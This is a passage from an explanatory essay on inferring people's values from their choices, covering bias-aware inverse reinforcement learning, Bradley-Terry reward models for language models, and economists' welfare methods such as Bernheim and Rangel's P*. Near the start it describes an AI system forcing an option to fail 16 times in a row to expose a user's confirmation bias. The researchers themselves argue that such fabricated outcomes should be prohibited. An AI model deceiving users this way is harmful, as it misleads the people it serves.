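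The theorem does depend on the observer not seeing the outcomes. In the simulations, an observer who could see them learned which user was which. An assistant that recommends driving routes can measure how long each journey took, so it is in a better position than the system in the theorem. But it then has to assume that the driver wants a fast journey.

### Making things fail on purpose

Unlike a static bias, confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes. In the version Biechy and colleagues study, the user recognizes every success but mistakes many failures for successes. If the user expects an option to succeed with probability m, the chance that they recognize a failure is at most C(1 − m)^p, where C is a positive constant and p is greater than 1. This limit falls as the user becomes more confident that the option will succeed.

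Biechy and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the starting beliefs, a user like this has some chance of picking an inferior option at the start, never registering a failure and never trying anything else. They simulated four options with success rates of 50%, 80%, 60% and 30%. After 1,000 choices, the biased users had missed 17 times as much reward as the unbiased ones.

The AI system can expose this bias by making an option fail. Suppose a user is as confident in an option as someone who has seen it succeed five times and fail once, which gives an estimated success rate of 5/6, or 83%. The system makes the user choose that option 16 times in a row and makes it fail each time. An unbiased user now estimates the rate at 5/22, or 23%, and will probably choose a different option. A biased user who mistook all 16 failures for successes estimates it at 21/22, or 95%, and will probably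 choose the same option again.

By Theorem 5.2, if the user starts out confident enough, a finite run of forced failures lets the system identify the bias from the next choice with an arbitrarily small chance of error. For one target, the theorem guarantees success after 260 rounds, but in simulation about 16 were enough, and the system was right 95% of the time. A gentler version never forces a choice and makes the option fail only when the user picks it freely. This version took 27 rounds but subjected an unbiased user to about 10 failures instead of 16.

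Forced failures can't reveal every static bias. A user who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0) registers each forced failure as a failure, just as an unbiased user would, and the two continue to act alike. Forced successes might distinguish the two users, since the biased one would miss some, but the theorem does not cover that experiment.

When v is above 0, forced failures do make a difference. The user with u = 0.2 and v = 0.8 would mistake four in five of them for successes. Biechy and colleagues have not worked out how many rounds the system would need in such cases. They also do not know whether choices alone could identify confirmation bias, since Theorem 4.3 covers only static bias.

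Qwen3-4B also received the records of these experiments. Its yes-or-no verdicts were only 68% correct after 256 rounds of forced choices. Its confidence scores were more informative, ranking a biased user above an unbiased one 92% of the time at 50 rounds. In a separate test, Qwen3-4B played the user. After reading a track record that made an option look good, it reported up to 35% of failures as successes, though it never misreported a success.

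Nobody has run the experiment on people, and 16 faked failures in a row would make most participants leave. Biechy and colleagues think fabricating outcomes should be prohibited, and that any test on people should use real counter-evidence, with consent and low stakes.

Even with consent, the experimenter would still have to interpret what users do. A regular at a café might get 16 bad meals in a row and come back for a seventeenth. In the bandit model, users care only about successes, so if a good meal counts as a success, coming back suggests confirmation bias. But the regular may know the food is bad and come back for the company. The experiment can distinguish a biased user from an unbiased one only if the experimenter already knows what the user counts as success.

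### Learning biases from examples

Other researchers have tried to infer biases and wants together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives its simulated diners a form of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. This multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet on day 30 take the $100 rather than wait another day for the $110.

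In one example, a diner eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the café trip, the diner takes a longer route that avoids passing close to a doughnut shop. This detour makes sense for somebody who prefers the café and expects to be tempted. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. A version of the model without temptation gave the result that the diner prefers doughnuts and the café visit was noise.

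Evans and colleagues could separate values from biases because they specified a short list of possible biases and prior probabilities for each explanation. They used human judgement as their standard of success, so the result is stronger evidence that the model draws inferences as people do than that people draw the right ones.

A known bias can even help an observer infer what a person values. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a choice between two rewards that are close to a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, but the observer can only infer which is larger by already knowing that the person is an optimist.

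Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn biases instead of listing them in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner, using simulated demonstrators that moved around small grids containing good and bad squares. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some misjudged risks.

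Their first assumption was that a demonstrator plans in the same way on every grid. This isn't enough by itself, because it doesn't rule out flipping the signs of both the planner and the rewards. They therefore also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so that training can start from a network that imitates an optimal planner, or that the observer already knows the rewards on most of the grids.

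The table gives results for a demonstrator that doesn't foresee its own temptations. The middle column is the reward that an optimal planner collects when it pursues the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible. The last column is the accuracy of predictions on new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

| Assumption | Reward collected | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 86.4% | 60.1% |
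| The demonstrator errs only at random | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Same planning on every grid, and most rewards known | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Same planning on every grid, and close to optimal | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Same planning on every grid, and nothing more | 2.6% | 71.1% |

The method with the fewest assumptions predicted actions best, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Averaged over all 12 demonstrators, starting from an optimal planner raised the reward collected from 2.6% to 86.4%. Assuming that the demonstrator is optimal gave 67.0%, so learning the bias had some benefit. Shah and colleagues were still cautious, because the neural network was an imprecise planner. For a demonstrator that really was optimal, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the reward collected from under 90% to 98%, and they thought this difference outweighed the benefit of learning biases.

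### Recent work on attention and foresight

Later researchers have mostly gone back to specific biases with support from psychology. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, study drivers who notice only some of the objects on the road. The researchers assume the rewards are known. In their simplest simulation, reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10 and hitting a parked car loses 100. The researchers also specify the possible attentional habits in advance, such as a tendency to overlook ice.

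With those assumptions, they recovered the habits concerning ice and cones well from the behaviour of 1,000 simulated drivers. They had more trouble recovering a tendency to overlook parked cars. Hitting one is so bad that the need to plan around it outweighs the tendency, which therefore shows less in the driving.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether an observer could explain inattention as a preference. They took a driver who tends to overlook ice and fitted a model of an attentive driver who gets a bonus for driving on it. The fit was poor, because the inattentive driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed the first and largely avoided the second. So behaviour can count against some combinations of planner and reward, provided the observer limits the possible rewards, as this model did by allowing only a few kinds of bonus. Without such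 a limit, Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem applies, and for any reward function, some planner fits the behaviour.

The drivers in that study were all simulated, even in the part that used real traffic scenes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used records of real people doing two computer tasks. In one, 52 participants crossed a road on foot, and in the other, 47 overtook cars on a highway. Kim and colleagues assume that a single reward function applies throughout each task, and that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, which varies with the situation.

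The standard method, which assumes unlimited foresight, predicted 54.9% of the participants' actions in the crossing task and 62.9% in the highway task, while the new method predicted 64.7% and 71.8%. The inferred foresight also correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsiveness, which suggests that the method measures something real about how they plan.

That is good evidence that foresight varies, but it does not test the inferred rewards. Shah and colleagues could score inferred rewards because they had written the demonstrators' true rewards into the simulation. Banerjee and colleagues took the rewards as given, and Biechy and colleagues decided what would count as a success. Kim and colleagues did not know their participants' true rewards, so they scored predicted actions instead. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the method that predicted actions best had inferred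 almost worthless rewards.

All of these researchers assume that a true preference exists before they collect any data, so none of their experiments could show that a person lacks one. Someone who believes in true preferences can treat the assumptions as ordinary scientific hypotheses and look for independent support, as Kim and colleagues do when they cite laboratory work on how far ahead people plan. Steiner could accept all the evidence about planning and still ask what makes it true that one reward function underlies both the hurried crossings and the careful ones. An observer could instead suppose that pedestrians always look equally far ahead but care less about safety when hurried.

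## How far do inferred values shift when the model of the human changes?

Some changes to the model of the human barely affect the values an observer infers, while others reverse them. Both can happen when the observer sees only a single repeated choice.

Suppose that every weekday a website offers somebody two lunches, a curry and a salad, with the curry already ticked. The person keeps the curry 73% of the time. A common way to model such choices is the *logit rule*:

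P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Δ + b)))

A is the curry, and Δ is how much more the person values it than the salad. β measures how closely the person's choices follow their values. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows they pick the better option more reliably. (Economists also write β for the discount factor, which is γ here.) b is a bias towards the curry unrelated to its value, such as the effect of a box that is already ticked.

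A rate of 73% means that β(Δ + b) is about 1. The choices determine only this product, so the estimate of Δ depends on what the observer assumes about β and b.

| Model | β | b | Inferred value gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy chooser | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Careful chooser | 5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Default bias | 1 | 2 | −1 |

All three models fit the 73% exactly. The person prefers curry under both the noisy-chooser and careful-chooser models, which differ only in the strength of that preference. Under the default-bias model, the person prefers salad, and a helpful assistant would change the order.

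### Which mistakes can a model tolerate?

Without the bias term, the logit rule is the two-option case of *Boltzmann rationality*. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes Boltzmann rationality as the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning.

Assuming the wrong β scales all the inferred values by the same factor, so the ranking of options stays the same. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the observer infers the true rewards multiplied by the ratio of the person's β to the assumed β. If the person's β is 5 and the observer assumes 1, a true gap of 0.2 between the rewards of two options becomes a gap of 1.

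Using a single β distorts the relative sizes of inferred values if β varies between choices. Someone may order lunch carelessly, with β = 1, but choose holidays carefully, with β = 5. If they pick their preferred lunch 73% of the time, and the seaside over the mountains 73% of the time, an observer who uses β = 1 for both will infer that they care equally about the two choices. In fact, the difference in value between the lunches is five times the difference between the holidays.

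*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyzes which errors in the standard models still allow rewards to be inferred correctly. A model is *misspecified* if it makes wrong assumptions about how people choose. Skalse and Abate assume the observer has unlimited data and test whether the inferred rewards still rank all policies correctly. The Boltzmann model passes this test if only β is wrong, but fails it if anything else is.

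They also set an easier test, which is whether the inferred rewards at least identify the best policies correctly. The Boltzmann model passes if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The salad lover in the default-bias model fails this condition because they get their preferred lunch only 27% of the time. A model that assumes people always choose optimally tolerates essentially no error, even on this test.

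No standard model passes either test if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or about where actions lead. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct rankings of policies, as they had presumed in 2022 that it would. They measure the distance between reward functions from 0, for identical rankings, to 1, for opposite rankings. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance can reach about 0.5, which they consider very large. The same is true of small errors about where actions lead.

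Suppose somebody turns down a gym membership, and the observer assumes a yearly discount factor of γ = 0.90. One explanation is that the person assigns a reward of −1,000 to the effort of joining now and +1,110 to better health next year. The total is −1,000 + 0.90 × 1,110 = −1, so they refuse. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.91, these rewards total +10.1, and an assistant that applied them would sign the person up.

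An observer could have simply inferred that membership is worth −1 to this person, and then the error would do no harm. Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns the worst reward functions that fit, and they acknowledge that restricting the candidates might exclude these. But it is hard to exclude them without also excluding the true rewards.

### Do small errors stay small in practice?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured a model's error by the divergence between its choice probabilities and the person's, which is zero when the two are identical.

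The discouraging theorem applies when actions vary continuously. For any set of observations and any limit on the model's error, there is a possible person who stays within that limit but whose rewards are far from the inferred ones. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. They choose as the model assumes unless they have one extreme set of values, which makes them a billion times more drawn to a tiny window around the number the observer saw. That number is therefore strong evidence of the extreme values, but the observer misses it because their model has no such window.

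Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist. Their encouraging theorem rules them out by assuming a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that once an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it never becomes more attractive again as that reward rises further. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred rewards is at most 2/c times the model's average divergence from the human, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Hong and colleagues found that the condition fails in a simple navigation problem, even though it seems natural.

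They also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers gradually blended the players' actual habits into the assumed model, the error in the inferred position shrank. Simulated players who were short-sighted or had false beliefs about their surroundings gave similar results.

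Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure errors in rewards, because a reward function whose values are all close to zero is close to its own negative, even though the two recommend opposite actions. They also object to the assumption that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true of real data.

The encouraging theorem is also hard to apply to lunches, because it uses the model's error at the person's true rewards. If the true gap is −1 and the person has the default bias, they keep the curry 73% of the time, whereas a model without the bias predicts 27%. The researchers could measure such an error in Lunar Lander because they knew where the pad was, but someone observing lunches can't detect even this large error without already knowing that the gap is −1.

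### Wrong biases and missing information

Other biases, like that of the optimist near the hole, can also help an observer infer what a person values. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated biased people in 20 random environments, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew each person's bias exactly. For every kind of bias except one based on loss aversion, some degree of the bias made the rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

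They found the same in a driving simulation with four possible sets of rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake, but only when speed mattered enough. After watching this driver, the observer typically gave the true rewards a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for a blind guess.

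But when the observer assumed that a biased person merely made random errors, the inferences could be worse than if the observer had never watched the person. For example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An observer who assumes random error infers that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the distant one. The observer often did much better by assuming the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength.

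Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that an observer who works from a list of known biases will miss any that psychologists have not yet discovered. The observer may also lack information that the person had. For example, a doctor may withhold a drug because of something they noticed at the bedside but never wrote down, so the decision looks like a mistake to anyone who has only the records. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. Their method assumes that the doctor chose sensibly and the record is incomplete, whereas a model with a bias term might treat the record as complete and attribute the same decision to a flaw in the doctor's judgment.

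### How far do the rewards of real people move?

Kim and colleagues measured the shift in their data on people crossing roads and overtaking cars. Their model with limited foresight predicted actions better than the standard model but yielded similar inferred rewards. The correlation between each participant's rewards under the two models averaged about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the highway task.

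Even these figures may overstate the effect of changing the model, because much of the difference could come from randomness in training. When the researchers trained the same model more than once, the rewards from different runs correlated at only 0.80 to 0.88 for the new model and 0.83 to 0.85 for the old one.

Both models also inferred preferences that sometimes differed from what people did most often. Kim and colleagues divided the crossing task into ten kinds of situation by the pedestrian's position and how close the cars were. Participants stood still more often than they walked forward in six of the ten, but both models assigned a higher reward to walking forward in all ten.

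This is good evidence that inferred values can stay much the same when the model changes substantially. But the two models are closely related, because both assume that people pursue a plan and err at random, and they differ only in how far the plan extends. Neither has anything like the bias term b, which reversed the preference between lunches.

### The model of the human behind language models

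Developers commonly train language models on human preferences by showing people pairs of answers and asking which is better. They use the judgements to fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call the Bradley-Terry rule the predominant way to fit the scores. Under this rule, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

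1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, this is the logit model that economists use for choices between two options. In the notation of the lunch example, β is 1 and b is 0, so an answer that wins 73% of comparisons scores 1 point more than its rival.

Now suppose that raters are biased towards the longer of two answers, whatever it contains, with b = 2. A long answer that wins 73% of the time would then be 1 point worse than the shorter one, but training would still favour it.

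The rule also fails if preferences form a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this happens when different attributes dominate different comparisons. A rater might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone and C to A for its brevity, each 73% of the time. No scores can reproduce this pattern, so the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, as if the rater had no preference.

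More data doesn't remove such errors. Pukdee and colleagues proved that training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the real preferences, even if no scores fit well. In their simulations, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in predicted probabilities from 6.9 percentage points to 2.8 for raters who followed the rule, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for those who did not.

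Some researchers have altered the rule to allow for different amounts of disagreement. In a derivation of Bradley-Terry from a more general model, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) fixes the scale of the noise at 1. A reward model of this kind can represent disagreement only by moving the scores closer together. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, instead give each answer both a mean score r and a spread s. The probability that answer 1 wins is

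Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If an answer wins 73% of the time and both spreads are 1, the means differ by about 0.87. If both spreads are 3, they differ by about 2.6. The same votes can therefore come from a small difference that raters judge consistently or a large one that they judge erratically.

The order of the two answers doesn't change, since whichever wins more than half the time has the higher mean. But the size of the gap matters if a developer has to weigh an improvement on one request against a loss on another. Comparisons alone can't determine the scale, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the probabilities the same.

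Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two rough labels for each answer, one for whether it exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If an answer exceeds 0 in 84% of judgements and exceeds 1 in 50%, its mean and spread are both 1. If it exceeds 0 in 69% and exceeds 1 in 50%, its mean is still 1 but its spread is 2.

On four data sets in which raters often disagreed, this method outperformed the alternatives that Fang and colleagues tested, both in evaluations of the reward model and in training language models. The extra labels came from existing reward models and from language models acting as judges. Anyone who uses the method must therefore assume that these labels measure the same thing as the raters' comparisons.

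Disagreement between raters is a separate problem, because pooling their votes means deciding whose preferences count. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes standard reward learning as a possible hidden social welfare function.

### Models that predict equally well

A better model or fuller records would remove many of these errors. For example, a model that accounts for how Lunar Lander players misjudge gravity predicts their play better and gives a better estimate of where they meant to land. Someone who believes that people have true values would expect this improvement. Only models that predict behaviour equally well but give different accounts of what a person wants support the thesis that values are relative to the chosen model.

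The lunch example can produce both kinds of disagreement. Suppose the website sometimes ticks neither box and sometimes ticks the salad. The table shows how often the person would order curry in each case. It also includes a new default-taste model, in which the person values the salad 1 unit more than the curry but also gets 2 units of value from keeping whatever the website has ticked, perhaps because they enjoy not having to decide.

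| Model | Curry ticked | Neither ticked | Salad ticked | Better lunch for them when curry is ticked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy chooser | 73% | 73% | 73% | Curry |
| Default bias | 73% | 27% | 5% | Salad |
| Default taste | 73% | 27% | 5% | Curry |

If the person orders curry only 27% of the time when neither box is ticked, the noisy-chooser model is wrong, and so is the value gap of 1 that an observer inferred from it. In that case, the observer made an ordinary mistake, and the experiment corrected it.

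The default-bias model and the default-taste model predict the same orders for every arrangement of ticks, so orders alone cannot show which is correct. But when the curry is ticked, an assistant that accepts the default-bias model should change the order to salad, while one that accepts the default-taste model should leave it alone. Someone who believes in true values can still hope that other evidence will show which assistant is right.

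## How do economists judge welfare when choices are inconsistent?

Economists were inferring what is good for people from their choices long before anyone wanted an AI system to do it. Their traditional method, *revealed preference*, assumes that someone who takes x when they could have had y prefers x and is better off with it. As long as a person's choices are consistent with one another, the method needs no account of their biases. Psychologists then showed that people's choices are often inconsistent, so economists had to decide which choices to trust. They still disagree about whether there is a correct way to decide.

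### One mug, two values

In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and asked whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Every student left with either a mug or some money, so both groups had the same options. Yet the median chooser valued the mug at $3.12 and the median seller at $7.12. At a price of $5, a typical chooser would take the money and a typical seller would keep the mug.

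This is a *framing effect*, a change in people's choices caused by how the options are presented. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, use the mugs to show why such effects are hard to handle. Receiving a mug first seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, so the difference looks irrational. But that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

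They describe a similar experiment in which workers chose a snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for delivery a week later. The workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose late in the afternoon, when most of them would be hungrier. Hunger today seems irrelevant to a snack next week, but this doesn't settle whether the apple or the Mars bar was the right choice.

Some choices are easier to judge. When people buy electricity from a supplier that charges more than its rivals for the same product, hardly anyone doubts that they made a mistake, because we can rank the tariffs by price without knowing the buyers' tastes. We have no such independent ranking of mugs and money, or of apples and Mars bars.

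### Ranking only what people never reverse

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose still judging welfare by people's choices, but only where those choices don't conflict. They describe a choice situation by a set of options and an *ancillary condition*. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation, such as which option is the default, that may affect what the person chooses but that the economist treats as irrelevant to their welfare. They then define a relation, P*, that ranks option x above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

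Suppose an employer lets a worker save 3%, 10% or 60% of their salary for retirement. The worker takes 3% when the form defaults to a low rate and 10% when it defaults to a high one. When the form lists only two of the rates, the worker follows the same pattern and never takes 60%.

P* ranks both 3% and 10% above 60%. It doesn't rank 3% against 10%, because the worker sometimes chooses each when the other is available. An employer who relies on P* has a reason not to push the worker towards 60%, but no reason to prefer a 3% default to a 10% default, or the reverse.

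An economist can complete the ranking by deciding that some choices don't count.

| Choices that count | Ranking under P* |
|---|---|
| Those under both defaults | 3% and 10% above 60%, with no ranking between 3% and 10% |
| Only those under the low default | 3%, then 10%, then 60% |
| Only those under the high default | 10%, then 3%, then 60% |

There is a plausible reason for either exclusion. The worker may accept a low default out of inertia, so only the choice of 10% shows what they want. Or they may mistake a high default for the employer's advice and save more than they can afford. The choices support both explanations equally well. Discarding one default therefore requires a judgment about which choice is a mistake, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

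Bernheim and Rangel would like such judgements to rest on evidence that the person misunderstood the options. They mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. They failed to notice the traffic, so their choice to step out is a poor guide to what they want. This test is narrow and will leave many conflicts unresolved. If a worker reads the form carefully under both defaults but chooses differently each time, the test gives no reason to discount either choice.

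### What P* guarantees, and what it ignores

Revealed preferences can form a cycle, which leaves no best option. P* avoids this if the person has faced every possible menu. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. On a menu of all three, A would rule out choosing B, B would rule out C, and C would rule out A. But the person has to choose something, so the cycle is impossible.

P* also never ranks a rejected option above the chosen one when the choice counts. If the worker's choice of 3% from a menu counts, nothing else on that menu ranks above 3%. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other ranking with this property ranks only some of the pairs that P* ranks, so no ranking can compare more pairs without contradicting one of the person's choices.

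The drawback of this caution is that P* ignores how often people make each choice. If the worker took 3% a thousand times and 10% once, P* still wouldn't rank the two. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describe an alternative by Apesteguia and Ballester that uses frequencies. For each complete ranking of the options, it counts how many available options rank above the chosen one in each choice, then adds up these counts. It selects the ranking with the lowest total as the one that fits the choices best.

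Suppose the worker fills in ten forms, each listing all three rates, and chooses 3% on the seven with a low default and 10% on the three with a high default. Ranking 3% first and 10% second gives a total of three, because each of the three choices of 10% has one option ranked above it. Ranking 10% first and 3% second gives a total of seven, so the method picks the first ranking, with 3% highest. But the employer could reverse this result by printing more high-default forms than low-default ones.

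### The addict again

Before applying P*, an economist has to decide which features of a situation belong to the options and which are ancillary conditions. If "10% with a high default" and "10% with a low default" counted as different options, the worker's choices would not conflict, but they also wouldn't help anyone choosing on the worker's behalf.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating features of an option from ancillary conditions by asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A car's colour stays the same whoever chooses the car, so it is a feature of the option. The moment at which a person chooses concerns the chooser, so they treat it as an ancillary condition. They treat hunger as a fact about the world that affects how good each option is, so a person who eats only when hungry is consistent.

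An addict uses heroin during a craving and abstains when calm. It is not obvious where the craving belongs in a model of the addict, but we can treat it in four ways.

| Treatment of the craving | Result | Matching model of the addict |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the world, like hunger | Using is better during a craving, abstaining when calm | Switch |
| An ancillary condition, and all choices count | No ranking | None |
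| An ancillary condition, and choices during a craving don't count | Abstaining is better | Override |
| An ancillary condition, and choices when calm don't count | Using is better | Pressure |

In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel excluded choices people make in the presence of drug cues, citing neuroscientific evidence that repeated use corrupts how the brain forecasts rewards. This approach is close to the override model. P* can reproduce any of the three models of the addict, depending on what the economist decides before looking at any choices.

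### Starting from a model of how people choose

Other economists would rather explain the conflicting choices than set them aside. In a model by Salant and Rubinstein, which Infante and colleagues describe, a person has underlying preferences that don't depend on the frame. The frame triggers rules of thumb that affect the person's choices. An economist who knows the rules can try to infer the preferences from the choices.

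Suppose the economist believes that a low default makes the worker consider only low rates, while a high default makes them consider every rate. Then only the choice of 10% reveals a preference between the two rates, because the worker never considered 10% when they chose 3%. That preference is for 10%. If the economist believes instead that a high default makes the worker overlook low rates, while a low default makes them consider every rate, the same choices reveal a preference for 3%.

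Rubinstein and Salant, and separately Manzini and Mariotti, have argued that P* could leave many options unranked, because it does not rank any pair where choices conflict. Bouacida and Martin point to an example by Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay in which P* and a model of limited attention give different guidance. The two approaches can even give opposite rankings. Consider a worker who chooses among four pension plans.

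| Plans on offer | Plan the worker takes |
|---|---|
| A, B and D | A |
| A and D | D |
| A, B and C | B |
| A and B | A |
| A and C | C |

Suppose also that the worker never takes A from any menu that includes C. P* therefore ranks C above A.

Now assume the worker takes the best plan they notice, and that removing a plan they hadn't noticed doesn't change which others they notice. Removing B from the menu of A, B and D changes the choice from A to D, so the worker must have noticed B when they took A, and therefore prefers A to B. Removing C from the menu of A, B and C changes the choice from B to A, so the worker must have noticed C when they took B, and prefers B to C. They therefore prefer A to C, and take C from the menu of A and C only because they overlook A when C is there.

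An adviser using P* would recommend C, while one using the attention model would recommend A. The choices alone are compatible with both recommendations. Bernheim and Rangel could remove the conflict by excluding the menus on which the worker overlooked A, but they would need evidence of the oversight.

### How many options does P* fail to rank?

Bouacida and Martin tested the complaint that P* leaves too much undecided. They used laboratory data from students who chose among ways of receiving €48 in instalments, and field data from ten years of grocery shopping. In the table, a person's choices are inconsistent if their revealed preferences form a cycle. The last two rows cover only people with inconsistent choices.

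| | Laboratory | Groceries |
|---|---|---|
| People | 102 students | 1,193 single-person households |
| Share with inconsistent choices | 53% | 100% |
| Pairs of options that P* ranks | 9.6 out of 12 (80%) | 7,082 out of 7,140 (99.2%) |
| Average number of options per menu with nothing ranked above them | 1.32 | 1.31 |

So P* usually narrows a menu down to one or two options, even for people whose choices contradict each other. For 9% of the inconsistent students, however, it ranked half of the pairs or fewer. It also produced circles for 19% of the households. The guarantee against circles did not apply to the household data, because shoppers never face every possible menu.

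The laboratory result is more informative than the grocery result. In the grocery data, a basket counts as available if it cost no more than the household spent at the time. Suppose one basket costs more than another at the prices of both shopping periods. When the household bought the more expensive basket, it could have bought the cheaper one instead, but what it spent on the cheaper one wouldn't have covered the more expensive one. These two purchases can't conflict, whatever the household's tastes, which probably explains some of the 99.2%.

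A high average also matters less if somebody has to decide between options that P* doesn't rank. P* ranks two of the three pairs of savings rates, but the employer choosing a default needs a ranking of the third. However, Bernheim and Rangel prove that as a person's choices approach those of a perfectly consistent chooser, P* approaches the ordinary ranking. The choice of method therefore makes little difference for people who are nearly consistent.

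### Is there a rational agent inside?

Many behavioural economists want a complete ranking and think they can justify one. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls their approach *preference purification*. The economist treats inconsistent choices as the result of mistakes, then reconstructs the preferences the person would have acted on without those mistakes. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler identify these preferences with the choices people would make if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. They want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and they recommend designing forms and cafeterias with that aim.

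Infante and colleagues object that people might still choose inconsistently without any of these limitations. Their example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the cafeteria counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no correct way of weighing health against enjoyment for him to discover. If reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he breaks no rule by following his inclination towards whichever is at the front, as Joe does.

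"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" concludes that economists who purify preferences treat a human being as an *inner rational agent* trapped in a psychological shell. These economists try to infer what the agent wants, but no psychological theory explains how such an agent would form its preferences.

Infante and colleagues also examine a worked-out method of purification by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker. It is meant for professionals, such as a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The method can be applied to the Allais paradox, a famous puzzle involving four gambles.

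| Gamble | Chance of $2.5 million | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. This combination violates expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Let u be the utility of $500,000 and U the utility of $2.5 million, and let winning nothing have utility 0. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 means u > 0.1U + 0.89u, so 0.11u > 0.1U. Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 means 0.1U > 0.11u. Someone who accepts the theory has to give up one of these preferences, but the theory doesn't determine which.

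Bleichrodt and colleagues fit a model in which people give some probabilities too much weight and others too little. They then replace these weights with the true probabilities and recalculate, in effect treating the uneven weights as an error. Infante and colleagues reply that there is no false belief to correct. People facing these gambles have just read the probabilities and could repeat them accurately.

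The statistician Leonard Savage had the paradoxical preferences himself, even though they contradicted his own axioms. He redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred lottery tickets, changed his mind about gambles 3 and 4, and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but they see no reason to think that everyone who reflects must reach the same conclusion.

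### Hausman's reply

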